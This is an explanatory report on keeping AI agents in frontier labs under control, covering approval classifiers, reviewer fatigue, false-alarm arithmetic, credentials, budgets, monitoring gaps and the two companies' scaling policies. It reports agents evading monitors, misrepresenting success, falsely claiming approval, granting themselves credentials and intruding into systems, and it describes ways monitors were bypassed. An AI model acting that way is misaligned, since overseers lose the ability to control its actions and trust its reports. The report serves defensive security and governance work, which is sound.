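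False alarms were rare. In its first version, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of requests on real traffic at OpenAI, but Trębacz and colleagues measured that rate on requests that users had already approved. It shows that the reviewer seldom blocks requests that users approve. If the users approved requests without reading them, the rate is weak evidence that the approvals were right.

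Most of the misses that Anthropic examined occurred because the classifier identified an action as dangerous but treated something vague as permission for it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. As with the bank transfer, the consent was real but did not refer to the particular action. Anthropic has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

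Evidence from actual use also favours auto mode, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

Neither company claims that its reviewer is a firm barrier. Red-teamers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review should not count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or cause damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

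Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### The dispute over constant approval

At the conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said that the "human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, who leads security work at the US Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to give AI agents few privileges, monitor them continuously and have them report back to employees.

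Anthropic's experiment suggests that a larger budget for reviewers would not settle the dispute. Each reviewer would see fewer prompts, but even testers early in a session approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. The main disagreement is over whether people who approve routine steps are checking them. If they are, Phogat's rule improves safety but is expensive; if they aren't, it produces a record of human approval for actions that nobody examined.

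On routine steps, the evidence supports Rojas. It comes mostly from programmers and paid testers, and border officials handling sensitive records may be more careful, but nobody has shown that they are. (As MeriTalk reports his remarks, Phogat did not say that "in the loop" means approving every step. If he means that a named person supervises the agent and can stop it, Rojas's plan already comes close.)

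Rojas's alternative assumes that tight privileges and monitoring will keep mistakes small enough to correct, but this fails for high-impact actions. If an agent sends law enforcement records outside the agency, monitoring reveals the loss only after it has happened. An agency should therefore keep human approval for actions that meet one of the four tests, and use caps, delays and staging to keep the number of these actions low. Asking for approval less often will not be enough by itself, because even the fresh testers approved many dangerous commands. The official who approves the release of those records also needs to see which records are going to whom, and to confirm the recipient without relying on the agent.

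## When most callers are legitimate programs

If people approve only a few high-impact actions, software has to decide all the remaining requests. In a frontier laboratory, most of those requests come from programs entitled to make them, and access rules written for employees don't suit these programs well.

Such rules assume that a person makes few requests, has a reason for them someone can check, and behaves predictably enough that an intruder would stand out. The engineer who copied a model to a new data centre met all three assumptions. She asked once, the approver could look up the data centre's opening date, and a second request that night would have looked odd.

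An inference server loads the full weights every time it starts, so a thief who controls the server can make a request that looks like any other restart. Training jobs read and write weights for weeks, and researchers are running more of them. OpenAI reports that in August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since its records began in January 2025, although its computing power also grew. Each experiment is meant to differ from the last, so an unfamiliar access pattern is weak evidence of theft.

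Research agents are harder still, because they choose their steps as they go. An agent can also write a plausible reason for any request, so an approver learns little from the reason.

### How many reviewers it would take

According to figures that Anthropic published in September 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000.

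Suppose that each agent made one request an hour that needed a person's decision, and that each decision took two minutes. The laboratory would need

30,000 × 2 / 60 = 1,000 reviewers on shift.

Covering every hour of the week with people who each work 40 hours a week would take 4,200 staff, not counting cover for holidays and illness. One request an hour is also a low figure. A billion decisions a month is about 45 an hour for each agent, and reviewing them all by hand would take some 45,000 people on shift. Even a company that could afford this would gain little from its agents. Mehta and Agarwal observe that a person who approves every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time".

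### Rare harm and false alarms

A laboratory could instead use a detector to pick out suspicious requests and show people only those. At one request an hour, 30,000 agents make 720,000 requests a day. Suppose that one in a million is harmful, and that the detector catches 99 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, the number of false alarms for each real case found is

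f(1 − h) / (dh) = 0.001 × 0.999999 / (0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 1,010.

The detector would raise about 720 false alarms a day and find a real case about every 34 hours. Hiring enough reviewers would be feasible, since at 20 minutes per alarm the work would fill thirty eight-hour shifts a day. But a reviewer who handled 24 alarms a day would see a real case about once in 42 working days, and people already approve dangerous requests when most of what they see is harmless.

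Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 percent would hardly change the ratio of real alarms to false ones. The false-alarm rate matters far more. For half the alarms to be real, it has to fall to about the rate of harm.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | False alarms per real case found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 720 | 1,010 |
| 1 in 47,000 | 15 | 21 |
| 1 in a million | 0.7 | 1 |

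The middle row uses the rate at which Anthropic's monitor blocked actions. This is roughly the highest the monitor's false-alarm rate could have been, because it counts every block as a mistake. The figure does not measure how many harmful actions got through, and any monitor can reduce its false alarms by blocking less.

Anthropic also runs a slower monitor that examines agents' records afterwards. It flags one to two cases in every 1,000, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), which is close to the rate in the top row. Mint reports that about 100,000 transcripts a week go on to further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach people. People therefore see about one case for every 2,000 flagged transcripts, so the arrangement works only if the automated ranking puts the real cases near the top.

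The rate of harm in the example is invented, and the true rate depends on what counts as harmful. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2 percent of sessions included severe cases of evading monitoring, and about as many included severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents merged code into a project's main branch without authorization.

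A rate per session can't simply replace a rate per request. But if 2 percent of requests were harmful, the same detector would raise about 15,000 alarms a day, with about 20 real cases for each false alarm. A laboratory probably has to deal with both common misconduct, which produces too many real cases to handle, and rare disasters, which are hard to find among the false alarms.

### Approving the program instead of the request

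Attestation avoids most of these decisions for inference servers, because people approve each version of the server program instead of each restart. If 1,000 servers each restart once a day, a weekly release requires one decision instead of 7,000. That decision resembles the requests that access rules were written for, because a release has an author, a purpose and a list of changes to review.

However, a single mistaken approval admits bad code to every server. A laboratory can try a new version on a few machines first, which limits the damage from an accidental bug. This protects less against theft, because a thief needs the weights from only one machine.

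Code review can also become overloaded. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review has become the bottleneck there. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, processed about a billion code changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. A laboratory that wants careful review of the programs that touch its weights therefore has to keep those programs small and change them rarely.

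A training job's configuration file determines which weights the job reads and where it saves its checkpoints, so someone who edits that file can make an approved program copy a model to the wrong place. The approval has to cover the configuration as well as the code, or the weight store has to restrict the locations that the job can use.

The program is the least informative part of an agent. Shajari notes that an agent's model, prompt, tools, memory, learned skills and subagents can all change while its identity and credentials stay the same. In some experimental systems, the agent revises its own prompt and memory as it works, and attestation of the software that runs it could stay valid throughout.

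A laboratory can require a new approval when it changes an agent's model or adds a tool, but not each time the agent's memory changes, which may happen in every session. Zhou and Zhang describe two partial remedies for skills. SkillGuard compares what a skill does while running with the capabilities it declared. SkillScope replays a task to find actions that go beyond what the task needs, then modifies the skill to restrict them, but it can find only those that occur during its replays.

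### A separate identity for each job

Two copies of an approved program may have different jobs. If the server that runs one model has its own identity, a simple rule can stop it from loading any other model, and nobody has to judge whether the request looks suspicious. MeriTalk reports that Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, a security vendor, recommends the same approach for agents, with a workflow divided among several agents and each given only the privileges its own actions require.

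If each of 30,000 agents began a new task every half hour, the laboratory would issue 1.44 million of these identities a day. Only a program can issue that many, which makes the program a valuable target. OpenAI's agents needed only some signing-key material to issue themselves administrator credentials.

Short-lived identities also make unusual behaviour harder to recognise. A monitor can compare an employee's requests with her past ones, but a caller created five minutes ago has no history. The monitor has to compare it with other jobs of the same type, and somebody has to define the types. If the laboratory treats all research agents as one type, nearly any behaviour will look normal. Narrower types make the comparison more precise but leave fewer past jobs to learn from.

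### Shared accounts and forgotten credentials

Programs often log in through service accounts, which belong to no particular person. When several jobs share one, it needs the permissions of all of them. If Jₖ is what job k requires, the account holds

J₁ ∪ J₂ ∪ … ∪ Jₙ,

and every job can do whatever any of them can. OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for the package server in this way, and the agents turned it into a message board.

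Credentials also outlive the jobs they were for. If a laboratory creates r credentials a day and each lasts T days, the number valid at any time is

N = rT.

If a system issues 1,000 credentials a day and each lasts 90 days, 90,000 are valid at once. If each lasts one hour, about 42 are. Automatic expiry therefore removes the need to search for most old credentials, and a register with a named owner for each remaining one covers the rest. Disuse is a helpful but unreliable sign, since a credential for disaster recovery may go unused for years. Disabling an unused credential, preferably after asking its owner, and waiting for complaints is safer than deleting it immediately.

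Independent figures on how widespread these problems are among AI agents are scarce. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agents from public information and correspondence with their developers, and finds that most developers share little about safety or evaluations. The audit that found leaked credentials in about 3 percent of agent skills covered published packages, not companies' own accounts. Expert opinion is easier to find. The participants consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among AI security priorities. (Some of the authors work for companies that could profit from such frameworks, as they disclose.)

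### Agents that create agents

The caller behind a request may be a person, an agent working for a person, or an agent that another agent created, as Ibrahim and Li point out. The number of callers can then grow without anyone deciding that it should. If every agent starts three others and this continues for five generations, one task produces

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 agents.

Even if no new agent has more authority than its parent, total spending can grow with the number of agents. For example, 364 agents with a limit of $50 each could spend $18,200. New agents should therefore draw on their parent's remaining budget, and the laboratory should cap both the number of generations and the total number of agents.

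Ibrahim and Li would let an agent act only under a delegation that traces back to a user and carries conditions, such as an expiry after ten seconds. This also helps with orphaned work, where a delegated agent continues a task after its parent agent has changed its plan.

Monitors also have to cover the new agents. In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). He found that a bug had left calls to subagents unreviewed. Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours.

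### Budgets for a whole fleet

Limits on individual callers do little to restrict the total when there are many callers. If 30,000 agents can each spend $20 a day, together they could spend $600,000 a day. A fleet-wide budget sets one limit for all callers acting for the same principal, and each request reduces what remains for the others. The budget can cover money, messages, deleted files or bytes leaving a network.

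Keeping the count accurate is hard at this scale. A billion decisions a month is about 370 a second, so a monitor handling them one at a time would have less than three milliseconds for each. A language model that takes two seconds to review an action would have about 750 reviews in progress at any moment, all relying on a total that might change before they finish. As with payments, a fast counter can reserve part of the budget before the review and return it if the reviewer rejects the action.

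A laboratory can also divide the budget in advance. Suppose it allows 30,000 outgoing messages a day and gives each of ten gateways an allowance of 3,000. Even if the gateways lose contact with one another, the total cannot exceed 30,000. However, a busy gateway may use up its allowance while another has thousands of messages left.

If all agents share a daily message budget, one agent stuck in a loop can use it up and force the other 29,999 to stop. Limiting each agent as well as the fleet prevents this. An attacker might still exhaust the budget deliberately to halt the laboratory's work, but this would at least be noticeable.

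A fleet of inference servers may need 1,000 full copies of the weights a day, so a daily cap that leaves room for extra restarts also leaves room for the one copy a thief needs. Such budgets are therefore better for controlling agents' actions than for keeping weights secret, except where they limit outbound data.

### Sampling

Checking a random sample costs less than checking everything and gives a good estimate of how often common problems occur. It is a poor way to find rare ones. If a laboratory reviews a share s of its transcripts and an incident appears in k of them, the chance that at least one comes up for review is

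1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2 percent sample of part of its internal traffic, Diario TI reports from the company's August 2026 risk report. An incident confined to one transcript would have a 1 in 500 chance of being reviewed. It would have to appear in about 350 transcripts for an even chance that at least one was reviewed, and in about 1,500 for a 95 percent chance. The sampled traffic included the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models entered real systems without authorization.

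The sampling rate comes from data up to 15 July and concerns a review of transcripts after the event. It is therefore consistent with the figures for August, when Anthropic's monitor checked every action on its most-used platform. A company can check most activity in one part of its operations and little in another, and an incident may well happen where it checks little.

Sampling also deters people from misconduct. When a tax inspector audits a few returns, for example, many other taxpayers become more honest. Deterrence may not work on agents. Shajari argues that agents do not respond to career or reputational incentives as employees do, and do not face penalties in the same way. A laboratory should therefore rely on sampling only to detect problems. It can detect more of them by sampling risky activity more heavily, for instance by reading every transcript in which an agent touched credentials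 and few of those in which it only edited text. This works as long as someone has guessed correctly which activities are risky.

### Automated approvers

Only another program can judge hundreds of requests a second in any detail. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors, often built from developers' own models, are now the main way of overseeing agents inside the laboratories. They propose that outside evaluators working inside a company test separately whether the monitors cover every setting, whether they would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and whether they can be trusted.

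A second automated check could, in theory, solve the problem of false alarms. Suppose a second detector, as accurate as the one in the earlier example, reviewed the 720 false alarms a day. If the two detectors' errors were independent, fewer than one false alarm a day would remain, or about one for each real case. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's mistakes, as another copy of the same model might, about 360 would remain.

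The strength of the monitor matters too. In tests described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents attempted a side task alongside their assigned one while another model tried to spot it. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors are weaker than the models they watch, according to Diario TI. A weaker model is usually cheaper to run on every transcript and may not share all of the agent's faults, but it may fail to follow what a stronger one is doing. Rein found that very basic attempts at manipulation fooled Anthropic's monitors.

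Some failures occur because the monitor never receives a request, rather than because it misjudges one. Rein could make monitoring of his traffic much less likely by changing one environment variable. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026. They found that about 10 percent of the traffic from OpenAI's coding agent that should have been monitored might have gone unreviewed between May and July. An agent could also delay monitoring indefinitely by never returning control to the user, and two caller-controlled settings turned it off entirely. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these faults. The general remedy is for the service that carries out an action to refuse it if the approver has not responded.

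The service also has to get the answer directly from the approver. Selena Zhang found severe cases that included agents falsely claiming approval from review agents. If the approver signs its decision, such a claim has no effect.

A laboratory can use fake requests to test automated approvers, just as it can to test human ones. If the approver catches all of 300 representative fake requests, the laboratory can be about 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 fake requests with no misses. The result holds only for requests like those in the test, and an attacker will look for a different kind.

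People still have to respond to what the monitors find. Diario TI reports that by late October 2026, OpenAI's system alerted staff outside its frontier training work only during office hours, and that alerts for internal traffic from its coding agent were off. An agent working overnight can do a lot before anyone arrives. The software therefore has to block the most damaging actions until a person reviews them, even if some legitimate work stops until morning.

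### One customer behind thousands of accounts

Outside callers can also look ordinary when examined individually. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What the requests sought |
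|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, or 11 a day over an assumed 60 days, which many real customers exceed. The requests didn't look harmful either. In Anthropic's example, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. The pattern became clear only when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

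The copying did not require the weights. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, at 4 bytes a token, all 16 million would total 64 GB. RAND's suggested output limit would allow 100 GB a year for a 2 TB model, so a cap strict enough to prevent theft of the weights would not have stopped the copying.

The natural control is a budget for each customer, which requires the seller to know which accounts belong to the same customer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Investigators linked accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing, internet addresses and details attached to the requests. They caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still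 running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors. Anthropic says it has high confidence in them and that industry partners corroborated some, but its post includes neither the underlying records nor replies from the three companies. Anthropic also acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate technique that laboratories use to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) notes that the boundary between the alleged conduct and standard industry practice is blurred. Anthropic objects to who collected the answers and how, based on its terms of service and regional restrictions.

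Linking accounts also produces false alarms. A university may have hundreds of students on one network sending versions of the same assignment, and an insurance company may run one prompt on 50,000 claims. Either could look like a copying campaign. Anthropic has built tools to detect coordinated accounts, shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers, and is developing ways to make answers less useful for training. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudulent accounts used most often. Genuine students, researchers and founders now have to pass those checks too, and a well-funded competitor can still pay a reseller to keep trying.

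## What developers have committed to

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models both entered other organisations' systems without authorization in 2026, have published policies for protecting their most dangerous models. The policies, which each company can revise, set out what level of capability requires stronger protection and what the company will do if that protection is not ready. Anthropic has also named the attackers it means to stop.

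### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic used to organise its promises by AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safeguards matched to what a model can do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to apply the matching level if a model reached a threshold, or if Anthropic could not show that the model was below it.

| If a model could | Protection required for its weights |
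|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 |
| Substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes | ASL-4 expected, with details to follow |
| Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3, plus a written case that the model's own goals do not make it dangerous |
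| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4, meant to stop thieves backed by states |

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out. The standard covers attacks by activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, some employees, and states that attack broadly without singling Anthropic out. It does not cover attacks by states that target Anthropic specifically, or by about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. In RAND's terms, this is roughly protection against OC3 attackers but not OC4.

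Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including the egress limits and two-party approval for access to weights discussed earlier. Others include allowing only approved programs to run on employees' computers, requiring cryptographic signatures on changes to sensitive code, and planting decoys to reveal intruders. According to the policy history in Anthropic (2026), the company planned in 2024 to use fake model weights as decoys, end persistent, high-privilege access to the real weights, and give researchers tools that do not access those weights directly.

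The number of controls is a poor measure of their strength. RAND's framework for SL3 has 262, but two organisations can divide the same work into different numbers of items. Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range the standard anticipated. That figure measures effort, and an attacker may still exploit a single badly configured control.

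### The employees it leaves out

On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it refers to access rather than skill. It covers any insider who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. Under this standard, Anthropic therefore does not claim to be highly protected against employees who can use the two-party approval system, although that system still makes theft harder for them. RAND's SL3 benchmark, by contrast, is meant to stop disgruntled employees.

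Anthropic argued that neither of its two main threats depends mainly on stolen weights. The first is a weapons catastrophe, which in its view would require large numbers of people to have an unguarded model. They are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. The second is automated AI research, where the danger comes mainly from models sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require stolen weights.

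The argument that few people could steal the weights is the weakest part of this, because one employee who steals them can pass them to any number of users. The comparison with jailbreaks is stronger, but it depends on how good the safeguards against jailbreaks are. As those improve, theft becomes a larger share of the remaining risk.

The standard excludes misconduct by these employees but still covers criminals who hijack their accounts, so Anthropic has to protect those accounts.

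### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

A critic has argued that Anthropic does not meet even this narrower standard. The argument goes as follows:

1. Anthropic promises to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres, so their machines hold its weights.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, the company's own team could get almost unlimited physical access to those machines.
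4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.
5. Anthropic is therefore not highly protected against some of the corporate espionage teams it promised to stop.

The critic complained that the policy promised something Anthropic could not deliver, which would make its other promises harder to rely on. The critic did not think such a theft was likely. One estimate in the exchange gave about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year.

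An Anthropic security executive said that the company applies ASL-3 protections wherever it deploys its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. This fits the published report, in which Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, such as multi-party code review, audit logs, protection against insider threats and approval for access to deployed models.

The other reply was that if a partner's staff count as insiders, those who can reach the systems that process weights are "sophisticated" insiders, and the May 2025 change excludes them. The critic answered that the definition is a footnote to the words "internal employees", which most readers would take to mean people who work for Anthropic.

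An Anthropic employee then narrowed the disagreement, having understood "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorized access to the weights. The employee did not know why the footnote referred to access to systems instead. On the employee's reading, a cloud company's technician who can touch a server but has no authorized access to the weights is still in scope. The employee thought Anthropic was highly protected against such people but was not familiar with all the details.

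On the fourth premise, defenders of the cloud companies point out that having physical access to a server is different from being able to read its data. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own operators cannot access customers' data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in that design. The interposer attacks did use physical access to defeat Intel's and AMD's protections, but nobody has publicly shown that such an attack works on the machines that run Claude.

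The critic's reading is better, since a promise to stop corporate espionage naturally includes espionage by the companies that host the model. Whether Anthropic breaks the promise is unresolved. Settling that would require a published test by people with physical access to a partner's servers.

### What the 2026 policy kept and dropped

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

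| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that theft will not help individuals or small teams cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
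| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the models, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument against sabotage, probably including restrictions, code review and monitoring |
| Automating the work of top research teams | Research into extreme security, and central logs of AI development | Roughly SL4, with controls on employees up to the chief executive |

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and dropped the obligation to reach ASL-4. Version 2.2 required protection against theft by state-level attackers before Anthropic trained or deployed a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic lists that protection only among its recommendations for the industry and says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

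The recommendation on chief executives is to have an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring strong enough to stop even the most privileged employees from getting around it. This addresses the problem of leaders who can change the rules that bind them, and it goes further than ASL-3, which does not cover those employees. But it too is a recommendation, so Anthropic has not promised that its own chief executive will be unable to use a model without safeguards.

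Neither column has a threshold for cyber attacks. Version 2.2 had listed them as a capability that Anthropic would keep assessing and might address with tiered access or a gradual release. The omission is notable because the best-documented incidents of 2026 were intrusions by AI agents.

Anthropic's own plan for agents' permissions is mostly to monitor what agents do. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027. It will use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". The policy recommends that the whole industry compartmentalise and restrict AI systems. It does not specify separate credentials for agents, spending caps or approval of particular actions, although Anthropic uses some of these controls in its products.

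### The argument for depending on competitors

Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Weight theft illustrates part of this argument. Suppose that four developers have equally dangerous models. Thieves have a 30 percent chance of success against each of three developers and a 5 percent chance against the fourth, independently. The probability that they steal at least one model is

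1 − 0.7³ × 0.95 ≈ 67 percent.

If the careful developer reduces its own risk from 5 percent to 1 percent, the total falls only to 66 percent. If no one else had such a model, the same improvement would reduce the total from 5 percent to 1 percent. And if all four developers reached the 5 percent level, the total would be

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19 percent.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic wants rules for the whole industry. The argument has limits, because the first developer to reach a dangerous capability for a time has the only weights worth stealing to get it, and its own security matters most during that period.

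The policy takes account of this in its commitments to delay. These apply only to a "highly capable" model, one that meets the threshold for automating AI research. Let H mean that Anthropic has such a model, or in the first case will soon have one. Let L mean that it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Let C mean that it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Let S mean that Anthropic's own safeguards are good enough. In simplified form, Anthropic promises to delay if

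H and (L or C) and not S.

The standard Anthropic has to meet depends on its position relative to competitors. If it is ahead, it needs a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If its competitors are careful, it has to reduce overall risk at least as much as they do. If Anthropic promises to delay because it is ahead, that promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

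If a competitor is close behind and careless, L and C are both false, and under the formula Anthropic has no duty to delay, however weak its own safeguards are. Yet the company rewrote the policy for this situation. It also has no duty to delay if it cannot find out what its competitors are doing. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its leaders.

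A model that could help develop new biological weapons would not trigger the commitment either, unless it could also automate AI research. Reaching that threshold would require either that Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or that the pace of AI progress had doubled for reasons that probably include automation. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the second condition, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research as soon as early 2027, so the commitment may apply soon.

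### OpenAI's thresholds and the pause over Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical capability. It requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches High capability. If a model reaches Critical capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

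This difference matters for agents because a model can do damage in a test long before anyone deploys it, as the intrusion into Hugging Face showed. If the model is only at High, a deployment rule applies too late to prevent such damage, so any protection during testing has to come from elsewhere.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI acted before it was certain that the model had crossed the threshold.

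Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it was tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions in its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). While it strengthened the safeguards, it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

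These are sensible places to start because the agents in July exploited both a network route and a shared credential. The announcement alone does not show how much narrower the permissions became. OpenAI's later account of AccessManager, its service for granting temporary access, is better evidence of what changed, but it is also the company's own description.

The pause shows that OpenAI was willing to delay expensive work for security. It is less clear how far the framework caused the pause. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research, and a company without written thresholds might also have stopped after such an intrusion. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

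Both companies leave the main decision to their executives. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. A risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only if a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar risks. An executive who wants to release a model can therefore also be the one judging whether its safeguards are sufficient.

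OpenAI (2026) has a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices align with new laws in California and Europe. It applies parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also covers internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework therefore leaves out some of OpenAI's commitments.

### Exemptions for vetted users

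Safeguards against misuse can block legitimate work. For example, a vaccine laboratory may need pathogen information that a filter would treat as help with a weapon. ASL-3 lets Anthropic relax its filters for customers it has vetted.

Anthropic considers organisations with which it already has a relationship for exemptions from certain filter actions. It checks that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security measures and has complied with the usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor how approved customers use the model, and can switch the filters back on if it sees possible misuse or a request outside the exemption. The standard requires the replacement controls to give the same level of assurance as the filters, for example through user vetting, secure access, monitoring and stored logs.

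This applies the principle of least privilege to a model's abilities. Anthropic can withdraw an exemption immediately because the weights stay on machines it controls or has approved.

Vetting an organisation does not establish who is using its account, so anyone who steals the vaccine laboratory's credential gets the exemption too. A copying campaign like the one that used thousands of fraudulent Claude accounts would also have a strong reason to pose as a trusted laboratory. An exemption would be safer if it applied to named people and separately identified agents and expired when their project ended.

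### What outsiders can check

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, offers some criteria for judging a company's security promises. It argues that OpenAI should state which attackers it plans to withstand and which it does not, report security incidents, make it very hard even for staff to download the weights, and have a plan for being able to reach SL5.

By these criteria, OpenAI has improved in at least two ways. It published a technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, whereas the critic says it had previously declined to share security incidents. It has also described multi-party approval for access to weight storage. The critic used Anthropic's policy as the model for naming attackers, but the dispute over cloud staff shows that even a list of attackers can leave important cases unclear.

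Critics of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy object that the company now judges its own arguments. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, anticipates objections from readers who miss the old "hard commitments". It points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises.

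Anthropic's old promise was never as firm as it sounded, but it gave outsiders a clear way to tell whether the company had broken it. They could ask whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the required safeguards existed. Now they have to judge whether an argument is strong, often without seeing all the evidence.

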